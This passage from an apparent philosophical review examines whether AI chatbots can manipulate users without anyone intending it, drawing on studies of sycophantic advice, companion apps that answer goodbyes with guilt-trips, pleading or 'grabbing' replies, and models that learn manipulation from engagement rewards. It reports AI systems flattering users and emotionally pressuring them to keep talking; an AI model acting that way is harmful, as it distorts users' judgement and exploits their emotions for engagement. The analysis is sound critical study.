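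The researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly declined to endorse the user's action. For the general requests, this left a median of 885 of 3,027 replies per model. A chatbot that mostly gives neutral suggestions and takes sides only when it agrees with the user would score very high on this measure.

The models rarely wrote explicitly that the user was right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

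#### What flattery does to people

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic version that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

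In another of the experiments, some participants read that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although a model had written all of it. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from a machine, but it changed their judgement just as much. Participants also rated the sycophantic and the critical advice as equally objective, according to Stanford University. Many users know that chatbots flatter people, but they don't seem to allow for this when they judge a particular answer.

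Sycophancy of this kind fits Noggle's Mistake Account of manipulation quite well, because it gives people a false belief about their own conduct. It also fits the hidden-influence view, because people don't notice it happening. It fits less well with the idea that manipulation makes people do something for the manipulator's benefit, since a company gains nothing from a user staying angry with his brother, only from the user coming back. Cheng and colleagues therefore worry that developers have little commercial reason to remove the flattery, and that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made it worse.

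The researchers compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral version, because they found that people often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise than if they had talked to nobody.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they would like to hear, but the message in the farewell case makes the woman feel bad. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since they could just close the app. In records from three chatbots, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, and among very long conversations the share could exceed half.

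The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
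|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. This excludes Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, because the researchers chose it as a contrast. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%.

These are shares of goodbyes, and most conversations don't contain one. If users of the five apps say goodbye about as often as people did in the three sets of records, between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply of this kind. This is only a rough guess, because the records came from other chatbots. People who talk longest would get such replies more often, since they say goodbye more.

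#### Do the replies keep people talking?

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Five were manipulative and taken from the apps, and the sixth wished the person a calm and peaceful day. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

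| Tactic in the reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restrains the user, as by grabbing an arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
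| Protests that it is too soon to leave | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads that the user is abandoning it | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The shares, which leave out the rare replies that ignored the goodbye, add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. Some of the effect may come from ordinary good manners, since a question or a hint invites a reply in a way that a warm farewell doesn't. The researchers didn't test a harmless reply that also invited an answer, such as a question about the user's weekend plans. When they read 250 of the continued conversations, they found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving and 43% had answered politely, with one person reassuring the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

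People were being polite to the software, which suggests that a user who sends two more messages hasn't necessarily lost control of how she spends her evening. That hardly makes the tactics harmless, since the dinner guest in the first section also stays out of politeness.

The researchers also asked people how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, often to object. People did not stay longer out of enjoyment, and guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic, even the pleading reply that seemed designed to produce it. This is a problem for the farewell case, which relies entirely on guilt. However, the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt generally needs a closer relationship. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night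 for a year may well react differently, but no experiment here has tested that.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so at least one tactic works even when the user has almost no relationship with the chatbot.

#### What the tactics cost the company

If manipulative goodbyes drove customers away, companies would have a good reason to remove them. In a last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 for a neutral goodbye, 74 for the reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70 for the one in which it pleaded. The hint averaged 43, not really different from the neutral goodbye.

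The hint was thus the most effective tactic, and it did no measurable harm to goodwill toward the company, though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply when asked directly. In an announcement for a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate. This partly supports the hidden-influence view, since the tactic works better on people who don't see through it. But pleading and grabbing also worked, even though both are overt.

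### Harmful compared with what?

None of these experiments shows that people would be better off without chatbots. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this depends on what users would otherwise have done. The sycophancy study compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, but a man who has quarrelled with his brother is more likely to talk to his wife, who may take his side even more firmly than the chatbot does. In one of the experiments, the researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people have a confidant who would do that.

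How much a chatbot appears to relieve loneliness depends on what it is compared with. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to a stranger online did, while watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts did not. In another experiment, participants who talked to a chatbot every day for a week reported less loneliness on most days than those who didn't. Tappin notes that the experiments never compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family, which might well have helped more.

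In a four-week trial reported in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to end the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this result is a correlation, and it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

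Tappin's argument is a good one about harm, especially for claims about society as a whole, but it has less bearing on whether the influence is manipulation. If a companion app makes a woman feel guilty for going to bed, her guilt is just as inappropriate whether she would otherwise have spent the evening with friends or alone with nothing to do. Similarly, a host who manipulates her guest isn't excused because he would have been more miserable at home. The result of the comparison also depends on which alternative is chosen. An app that relieves loneliness and lets people leave without pressure is surely possible, since Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes in 200 attempts. Compared with such an app, one that also makes users feel guilty gives them nothing more that they need.

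### Instructions, side effects and role-play

A manipulative goodbye can have several causes. A designer may have asked for it in the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before a conversation, perhaps by telling the companion to be clingy. Training may have produced it as a side effect, as in the farewell case. Or the user may have asked for it. Someone who chooses to talk to a jealous vampire character can expect it to object when she leaves, and may be disappointed if it doesn't. These causes can also combine, for instance when a designer writes only "be emotionally expressive" and the model adds guilt-tripping because of what it has learned about how people talk.

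To tell whether a person intended a chatbot's manipulation, researchers need to know what caused it. Experiments can show this when the researchers control the whole system. Williams and colleagues knew that their model had been almost entirely harmless before training, and they never told it to manipulate anyone, so the new behaviour must have come from the rewards used in training. For sycophancy in commercial models, it remains unclear how much comes from training on feedback and how much was already in the text that the models had learned to predict.

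In Yun, Taranova and Wang's *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), by contrast, the designers wrote the strategy themselves. They built a companion called Day and gave it conversational goals that its users didn't know about. For a month, 22 adults chatted with it. Some felt pushed when it kept pressing them about their feelings, and one said that it had "a mind of its own". The researchers then revealed the instructions, which some participants found empowering and others found disenchanting. The study was small, but it illustrates how readily users can attribute a designer's plan to the chatbot itself. Users who encounter the same behaviour in a commercial app normally aren't shown the instructions behind it.

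De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their study of goodbyes can't establish where the replies came from, and they leave open whether the designers know how common the replies are. Still, their results contain some clues.

Role-play probably explains part of the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users write the characters. A reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm resembles a line from a romance story, and some users would read it that way. But the researchers' simulated user made small talk and never asked for a possessive partner. On Replika, where the researchers created new profiles instead of choosing existing characters, 31% of the replies were still manipulative.

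There is less evidence that the companies tuned these goodbyes to keep people talking. A system tuned for this should have come to favor hints, which kept people more than twice as long as pleading did. Yet only about one manipulative reply in six used a hint, while more than one in five pleaded. Pleading also annoyed people more than any other tactic except physical restraint. Chai's researchers described in 2023 how they trained chatbots to hold longer conversations, but Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps. This evidence is weak, because the experiment used strangers and the apps differ in many other ways. But it is what we would expect if many of the replies imitate how needy people talk and nobody selected them for their effect. That would still be unplanned, but it would differ from the farewell case, in which the company rewarded longer conversations.

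Flourish shows that companion apps don't have to behave this way. But its purpose, instructions and business model all differ from those of the other apps, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

Chatbot companies are much better placed than outsiders to find out why their chatbots exploit users' emotions, because they have the system prompts, training records and logs. A company could run the same model with and without a given instruction, or before and after training for engagement, and count the guilt-inducing replies to users' goodbyes in each case.

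Developers' published definitions of harmful manipulation don't always cover manipulation that nobody intends. When Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it described the danger as misuse, in which someone might exploit a model with strong manipulative abilities to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A test built on this definition measures how well a model manipulates people when somebody wants it to. A companion chatbot that makes its users feel slightly guilty every night could easily pass such a test, because no one is misusing it and no single conversation does severe harm.

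A test for manipulation learned as a side effect of training would have to examine what the model does when nobody has asked it to manipulate, and include the kinds of users it treats differently. Williams and colleagues argue that general benchmarks miss targeted behaviour because the benchmark questions don't resemble the conversations in which the model learned that behaviour. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer can do.

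## Can there be manipulation without an intention?

If manipulation requires an intention, then perhaps nobody manipulates the woman in the farewell case. That seems odd, since the app's reply affects her much as the host's sigh affects the dinner guest. But without that requirement, far too much would count as manipulation. A streak of mud on a bathroom wall can look like a large spider and send a man running from the room. The mud has given him a false belief and a fear that doesn't fit the situation, but nobody would say it manipulated him.

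The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson took up this dilemma in "Manipulative machines", a chapter in the 2022 collection by Jongepier and Klenk. Their blog post summarising their view, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024), adds a human example. Daniel has been sober for three months, after leaving a partner he used to drink heavily with. At dinner with friends he sees someone who looks very like that partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his judgement, but hasn't manipulated him.

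### The explanatory condition

Pepp and her colleagues keep the idea that manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, but they add a condition. When a behaviour or feature of one entity influences another entity, it is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence that entity, or others relevantly like it, in that way. The influencing entity may be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine.

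The mud fails this condition because it would have dried in the same shape even if everyone loved spiders. The stranger fails it too, since Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) describes two cases that the condition separates well. In the first, Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties on an invented network called Sharely, grows unhappy about her evenings at home and clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. Sharely's algorithm has learned that users like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. In the second, there is no advertisement, but her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment to suggest a concert. Alice may decide equally badly in both cases. But Brandon would have sent his message whatever her mood, whereas Sharely showed her the photographs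 and then the advertisement because of how people like her react to that sequence.

Joan's extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, but whether they are manipulation depends on why she keeps sending them. Suppose the relatives call, ashamed, a few days after each parcel, and that without those calls she would have stopped sending parcels years ago. Then their guilt helps explain the presents, which can count as manipulation even if Joan has never noticed the connection. They can't count as manipulation if she would have sent the same parcels to relatives who felt no guilt. This test seems about right, and somebody could in principle apply it by watching what Joan does if the calls stop, without having to work out her unconscious aims.

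The farewell case easily meets the condition, since the woman receives such a reply partly because of the effect guilt had on earlier users. Nobody at the company had her in mind, but the condition also covers effects on people relevantly like her, and thousands of other users had shaped the model before she first opened the app.

#### Selection for guilt, or only of guilt

The condition is stricter than it first appears because the guilt has to be what keeps people talking. In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to illustrate a similar point about evolution. Balls fall through a series of levels with smaller and smaller holes, so only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small.

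Suppose, similarly, that the app's pleading replies also tend to end in a question, and that people stay only because it feels rude not to answer. Training would then favour pleading replies because of their questions, and the guilt would be incidental, like the colour of the balls. The woman would feel just as guilty, but the effect of guilt on users would not explain why she received the message. The app might still manipulate her through her good manners. This is a real possibility, because De Freitas and colleagues found no evidence that guilt kept their participants talking.

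#### Copied guilt trips

Imitation is harder to classify, and it matters because many of the pleading goodbyes in companion apps may simply copy how needy people talk. Imagine a parrot that squawks "don't leave me" at departing guests because its owner does. The guests feel a little guilty and sit down again. It seems wrong to say that the parrot has manipulated anyone if it is only copying a sound, but more tempting if it has learned that the phrase keeps guests in the room, where they feed it peanuts.

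But the owner says "don't leave me" because it works on guests, so its effect on guests indirectly explains why the parrot says it too. The wording of the condition leaves open whether an indirect explanation is enough. If it is, the copying parrot meets the condition, and so does any chatbot that reproduces a guilt trip from its training text. A stricter reading would require the effect to explain the behaviour through the parrot's or chatbot's own learning or design. Two apps could then send the same sentence and make their users feel equally guilty, but only one would be manipulating its user.

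### Three ways to talk about manipulative machines

Pepp and her colleagues consider three strategies for making sense of the claim that machines manipulate people. One is to show that machines fall under the ordinary concept of manipulation. A defender could argue that some machines have intentions, or that the ordinary concept never strictly required an intention. Joan's case only slightly supports the second argument, because most people who find her presents manipulative probably suspect her of some hidden aim.

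Another strategy is to treat the claim as loose talk, like saying that the printer hates you. Perhaps "the feed is manipulating me" is just a quick way of saying that the people who built the feed are manipulating me. But the builders may not be manipulating anyone. The Cardiff post imagines an engineer at Instagram who wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and who measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm learns to show Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are repelled but can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated at least the second group into watching, even though the engineer had no idea that this would happen.

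The third strategy, which Pepp and her colleagues favour, is to revise the concept of manipulation to suit its purposes. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and people who now use the word for a machine aren't speaking metaphorically. The purposes here are to find out where responsibility for such influence lies and to prevent some of it. Under their revised concept, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, but it is still up to companies to take precautions before they release one. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also offers new characterisations of AI manipulation for a practical purpose. He wants AI-generated content to meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other.

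Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, distinguishes two standards for judging a revision of this sort. Under the narrow standard, a definition is good if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation. Under the broad standard, the effects of using the definition also matter, for instance when engineers design to it. Klenk considers it unresolved how far the broad considerations should outweigh the narrow ones. They do need some limit, because a company could also revise the concept to shield its products from criticism, and we would want to be able to object that its new definition was no longer about manipulation.

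### Manipulation without a manipulator

Pepp and her colleagues treat a machine, rather than a person, as the manipulator. Allen Wood argued in a 2014 chapter, with markets and advertising in mind, that manipulation can occur without any manipulator.

A market could produce this. Suppose a membership at a small-town gym is tedious to cancel, at first only because the owner is bad at answering letters. Members give up trying, so the gym earns more and opens a second branch with the same procedures. Rivals copy its contracts because they assume its success comes from good practices, and gyms that make cancelling easy go out of business. Ten years later, half the town is paying for memberships it doesn't use, though no owner set out to trap anyone. The procedures are common because they wear people down, as the explanatory condition requires, but the explanation is about the whole market rather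 than what any one seller was thinking.

Wood thought that advertising often manipulates people without deceiving them, and he found this "more appalling than reassuring". Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives an example of what might worry Wood. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

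Some words for influence don't require an agent. Fog can deceive a sailor, for example, even though there is no deceiver. So manipulation without a manipulator may not be a contradiction, even though robbery without a robber is. Pepp and her colleagues also allow that institutions can manipulate, so they could say that the market manipulates the gym's members. Their disagreement with Wood would then be smaller than his slogan suggests.

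Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* offers another way to make sense of Wood's idea. "Manipulation" can name a process or its result, and most philosophers have studied only what it takes to manipulate. Klenk asks instead what makes behaviour manipulated, and answers that an injustice must explain it in the right way. If Iago had been an android, Othello's belief about his wife would have been just as manipulated. If Iago had been honest and Othello had formed the same belief after a bad dream, Othello's behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Technology can cause or enable an injustice whether or not it is an agent, so on this account it can leave people manipulated without being a manipulator. But the account is only as clear as its notion of an injustice that nobody commits, which is at least as puzzling as manipulation that nobody intends.

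### The indifference view

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. A manipulator uses whatever works, and sometimes good arguments work. Klenk can therefore say that a politician who gives her voters sound environmental arguments only to win their votes is manipulating them.

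Another of his examples is a digital health assistant that reads a user's purchase history and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On the indifference view, this is manipulation if the assistant produces the sentence because shame reduces takeaway orders, but not if it does so because the sentence helps the user see what is wrong with the meal. It's hard to imagine an assistant for which the second explanation would be the best one.

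#### From carelessness to function

In 2021 Klenk called manipulation "careless influence" and gave it two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something through some method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. This definition still required an intention, because the manipulator had to choose the method deliberately.

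The later version changes the name because "careless" suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. More importantly, Klenk no longer understands the aim as something in a person's mind. It can be a function. A hard-to-use cancellation page has the function of locking customers in, and YouTube's "watch next" list has the function of keeping people watching. Klenk thinks a website can have such a function even if no individual, group or machine intended the result. The app in the farewell case would then count as manipulative, because its replies serve to prolong conversations, not to show the woman any reason to stay.

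#### Does indifference need a mind?

Ordinarily, only something that could care can be indifferent. So calling a system indifferent seems to imply that it has a mind, which the functional version was supposed to avoid. Klenk's own explanation in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) adds to this suspicion, because it adopts a "narrow reading" on which only the manipulator's motives count. On this reading, someone who honestly tries to reveal reasons and fails is not manipulating, but someone who is trying to do something else and reveals reasons by luck is. It is not obvious how to apply this to an app that has no motives and doesn't attempt anything.

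The definition can do without intention, however. It requires only that an output have a purpose and lack the function of revealing reasons, and an output can lack that function without a mind behind it. This lack would be trivial if no machine's output could have the function, but it seems that one could. Suppose a company trains a chatbot by rewarding replies only if users can afterwards explain the considerations on both sides of their decision. Revealing reasons would then help to explain why the chatbot replies as it does, even if it understood nothing. The companion app differs from this chatbot in how its company trained it, and we can identify that difference without looking for an attitude in either.

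The sense that indifference is a failing gets lost. A host who doesn't care whether her guest has good reasons to stay is treating him badly, but if a sentence doesn't have the function of revealing reasons, that is only a fact about where the sentence came from.

#### Comparing the accounts

The intention requirement, the explanatory condition and the indifference view agree on many cases. The table pairs the explanatory condition with the requirement that the influence bypass rational decision-making.

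| Case | Does it meet the intention requirement? | Can it be manipulation on the explanatory condition? | Is it manipulation on the indifference view, read by function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak of mud | No | No | No |
| Stranger who resembles Daniel's former partner | No | No | No |
| Joan's presents | Only if she has an unconscious aim | Only if the guilt helps to explain the presents | Only if the presents have the function of influencing her relatives |
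| Politician with sound arguments | Yes | No, since the voters reason well | Yes |
| Farewell case | Only if the company or the model has a suitable aim | Yes, if guilt is what keeps people talking | Yes |
| Feed that recommends good cookery lessons because people watch them to the end | No | No, if interest is what keeps people watching | Yes |

The last row shows how broad the indifference view is. The cookery lessons may be what the viewer would choose on reflection, but the feed recommends them because she watches, not because they show her anything about her reasons for watching. Klenk concedes that avoiding classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative remains a "key challenge". In 2021 he suggested that most machines can't aim to reveal reasons at all, in which case almost any purposeful influence they had would be manipulation.

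### Manipulation in biology

Biologists have used the word "manipulation" without assuming intentions for decades. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that an animal's signal is often better understood as a means of manipulating another animal's behaviour to its own advantage than as information given to that animal. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes a rapid begging call that sounds like a whole brood of hungry chicks, and the warblers bring it more food than they would bring one of their own. The chick needn't know anything about warblers. The call spread because chicks that made it were better fed and left more descendants.

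This is the explanatory condition in another form, since the call occurs in cuckoos today partly because it tends to influence warblers. It also fits a well-known account of function. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump, so pumping is their function. Klenk needs functions that don't depend on anyone's plans, and Wright's account provides them.

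Training a chatbot is more like breeding animals than like evolution in the wild, because people set the reward. Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for what happens when breeders keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. If generations of owners preferred puppies that looked mournful when they left, dogs might become very good at mournful looks even though no breeder had tried to produce them. The farewell case has the same structure, except that selection is based on minutes of conversation instead of the owner's affection.

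However, the biologists' sense of the word does not show that the app manipulates people in the sense that matters to ethics. Biologists who say that a cuckoo manipulates warblers aren't accusing it of anything or claiming that it bypasses the warblers' rational decision-making. They also usually identify the beneficiary by asking whose genes spread, whereas the app's replies benefit a company. But biology does show that it makes sense to say a behaviour exists in order to exploit someone, even if nobody designed it to do so. A philosopher who finds the idea of unintended manipulation incoherent would have to explain why the cuckoo is not a counterexample.

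### Can anyone tell why the app said it?

Graff thinks Pepp and her colleagues are moving in the right direction but objects that their condition is difficult to apply. Applying it requires knowing why a particular influence occurred, and it is often impossible to explain the output of a complex neural network. Graff does not want a company like Sharely's owner to escape criticism just because nobody can explain how its algorithm works. He therefore bases his own account on foreseeable risks to users' autonomy and stays neutral on whether to call the influence manipulation.

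This is a serious problem for a regulator with one suspicious message and no access to the company. But someone who asks why the model wrote a sentence may want it traced through billions of numerical weights, which nobody can do in any useful detail, or may want to know why the model writes sentences of this kind as often as it does, which is much easier to explain. Similarly, biologists knew why cuckoo chicks beg so loudly without being able to trace the call through the chick's brain.

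Suppose 2% of an AI companion's replies to goodbyes induce guilt before the company trains it for longer conversations, and 40% do afterwards. If nothing else changed, 38 of every 40 guilt-inducing replies after the training are due to it. Nobody can tell whether the woman's message is one of the 38 or one of the 2 that would have appeared anyway. But the training made her twenty times as likely to get such a message, which is surely enough for the effect of these messages on users to be part of the explanation for why she got one. The company would still need to check that guilt was what kept people talking.

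Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial app before and after training, so Graff is right that they will often be unable to show that the condition holds. But they often can't show a company's intentions either, and Graff himself complains that companies control their public statements too carefully to reveal them. Training is at least easier to investigate than intentions, because courts can subpoena records of it.

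### Harmless influence that somebody has optimised

Many influences exist because they work on people without their thinking about it, and that doesn't make them objectionable. Suppose an airport tests twenty designs for its emergency exit signs and keeps the one that gets people out fastest. That sign works because people follow it without deliberating. It is there because it influences them in this way, yet they would have no grounds to complain that the airport had manipulated them.

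One reply is that fast thinking isn't the same as bad thinking. Klenk points out that people accept most testimony without conscious reflection, and that relying on a mental shortcut can be entirely rational when the shortcut is reliable. On this view, an influence has to make people's decisions worse by some standard to be manipulative. The exit sign improves them, so it is not a counterexample to the explanatory condition. But this reply again raises the question of whose standard to use, and without a human manipulator, the standard can't be the manipulator's.

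Klenk can't give the same answer for the indifference view, because that view doesn't require anything to go wrong in the target. In 2021 he accepted that a great many sales would be manipulative on this view, since sellers rarely try to reveal their customers' reasons to them, and that much of what parents do with small children would be too. But he said that "manipulation" need not be a negative word, and that whether a given case is permissible is a separate question.

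### What happens to the accusation

That reply weakens the word "manipulation" as a criticism. People who say that an app manipulates its users normally mean to complain about it. But if parents, shopkeepers and cuckoos also manipulate, mostly without doing anything wrong, then saying so only describes what the app does. Baron's example of the odd apology suggests that ordinary speakers hear the word as an accusation, and an accusation has to be made against someone.

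Klenk's position here seems inconsistent. His blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) defends the label partly on the ground that when we learn a recommender system is manipulative, we immediately learn something about its ethical status. On his own broad definition we learn rather little, because the cookery feed has the same status as the companion app. Pepp and her colleagues have a stronger position because their condition limits the word to influence that bypasses people's judgement and exists because it does so. Such influence is nearly always objectionable in some way, even before anyone has been found responsible for it.

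#### Does the definition matter?

Anne Barnhill, whose counterexamples did much to discredit the hidden-influence view, suspects that the argument over the word "manipulation" has become a distraction. One can describe what an influence does to people and judge whether it is acceptable without first deciding whether it is manipulation. The philosopher Sophie Gibert likewise argues that the features of an influence matter more than how it is classified. In the farewell case, the relevant questions are whether the woman's guilt fits the situation, whether she can leave easily, how often the app does this and to whom, and whether the company could have trained it differently. Once those questions are answered, deciding whether to call it manipulation would add little.

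This seems right about single cases but is less convincing about rules, which have to cover cases nobody has examined yet. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each reveals some things and leaves others in the dark, and he adds that different definitions lead engineers to build different products. If a company forbids manipulation and its engineers take that to mean hidden influence, they could comply by adding a line under each goodbye to say that the message may encourage users to keep talking. The woman would read the line, feel guilty and stay. Engineers who applied the explanatory condition would have to change what they reward.

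## Could the company or the AI system have the intention?

People who think manipulation requires an intention can still hold that the woman in the farewell case is manipulated, if they can find someone or something that has the intention. Graff considers the company, its employees and the algorithm, and thinks none of them gives critics of social media a secure basis for the charge of manipulation. He is mostly right about the employees, but the case against the company is stronger than he allows. The algorithm is the most difficult of the three, because there are now several ways to test whether software has an aim.

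### The company

Many philosophers think that saying a company "plans to enter a market" or "wants to cut costs" is only shorthand for what people intend. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, each intends to fit in with the other's plans, and both know all this. Only the two painters have intentions. If that is the only kind of group intention, the companion company intended to make users feel guilty only if its members intended to.

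Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised well enough to form beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently. Their main reason is that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors have agreed to release an update if it is lawful, safe and profitable, and they vote on each point separately.

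| | Lawful? | Safe? | Profitable? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a company's board releases an update that every director thinks it should hold back. To predict what the company will do next, we need to know the board's view, because the directors' own opinions would mislead us. A follower of Bratman could reply that each director still intends to abide by the vote. Even if that is true, a company can pursue a plan that none of its members would have chosen.

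This means a company can have an intention of its own. It doesn't show that the companion company had this one, since its board never voted on using guilt.

#### Does wanting revenue count?

Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, look for the intention in commercial design. They think companies use websites and apps as tools to manipulate people, in the way that states use laws as tools to coerce them.

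They quote Google's advice to developers as evidence of the intention: "To maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app." Graff replies that this reveals nothing about *how* Google wants anyone to influence users. He is right about this quotation, because a developer could follow the advice by charging a one-off fee, and businesses of every kind want revenue.

But Nys and Engelen also have better evidence. They quote Facebook's founding president, who said the company had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". His statement does describe a kind of influence, although it is one man's account of a company he no longer ran.

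A better argument starts from Baron's view that manipulation requires only an aim to influence people and recklessness about the means. A company could have both without deciding to use guilt to influence people. Nys and Engelen add that a company's designs are better evidence of its intentions than its denials. If tired people choose badly and a company designs its site to tire them, it can't convincingly claim that it only wanted to sell things.

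The aim of making money is closer to an aim to influence people in some businesses than in others. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) describes CarynAI, a chatbot that the influencer Caryn Marjorie marketed as a "virtual girlfriend" version of herself. It cost a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. A business that charges by the minute can hardly want more revenue from its existing customers without wanting them to talk for longer.

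It doesn't matter much that nobody at the companion company had this particular woman in mind. A fraudster who posts the same begging letter to ten thousand addresses has surely manipulated the pensioner who sends him money, even though he has never heard of her.

Recklessness is harder to establish. A company that never looked for guilt trips might be reckless, but one that tested for them before release and removed those it found wouldn't be, even if it missed a few. If someone in charge reads the logs, sees that pleading keeps people talking, and keeps the model for that reason, the company now intends to use guilt, whatever it intended when it trained the model. The answer in the farewell case may therefore change after launch, once someone at the company studies the logs.

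Nys and Engelen find the same indifference even in companies whose products help people. A fitness app may get its users to run more, as they wanted, but the company cares about this only as far as it pays. This seems too harsh if it is meant as a complaint about apps in particular, since Adam Smith's baker, whom they mention, also feeds his customers out of self-interest. They can distinguish the baker because they think manipulation also typically works by hidden and non-rational means. But then the means explain much of what they wanted the intention to explain.

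### The people who work there

Some employee may have had the intention even if the company did not. Graff objects that a group can sometimes foresee a harm that none of its members could reasonably have foreseen, and nobody can intend what they couldn't foresee.

This might happen at the companion company. A manager sets a target for longer conversations, and an engineer turns the target into a reward. An annotator notices that some replies sound needy but doesn't know what the training rewards. A psychologist on another team knows that guilt can keep people in relationships but has never read the replies. None of the four could have predicted the problem alone, but they could have predicted it if they had talked to each other.

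This excuse has become weaker as researchers have published examples of models learning such behaviour. An engineer who rewards conversation length today can foresee that a model may learn it too. However, foreseeing an effect is different from intending it. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but would be glad if it didn't. The engineer chose a reward and left the method to the training, so he can still truthfully say he never meant to make anyone feel guilty. Graff's conclusion still holds, but his reason for it no longer covers every case.

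Wanting the outcome wouldn't be enough either. In an old philosophical example, a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally. Similarly, suppose one engineer privately hoped that users would feel guilty, but her hope had no effect on the training. Her hope would not make the influence intentional, because an intention has to guide the influence.

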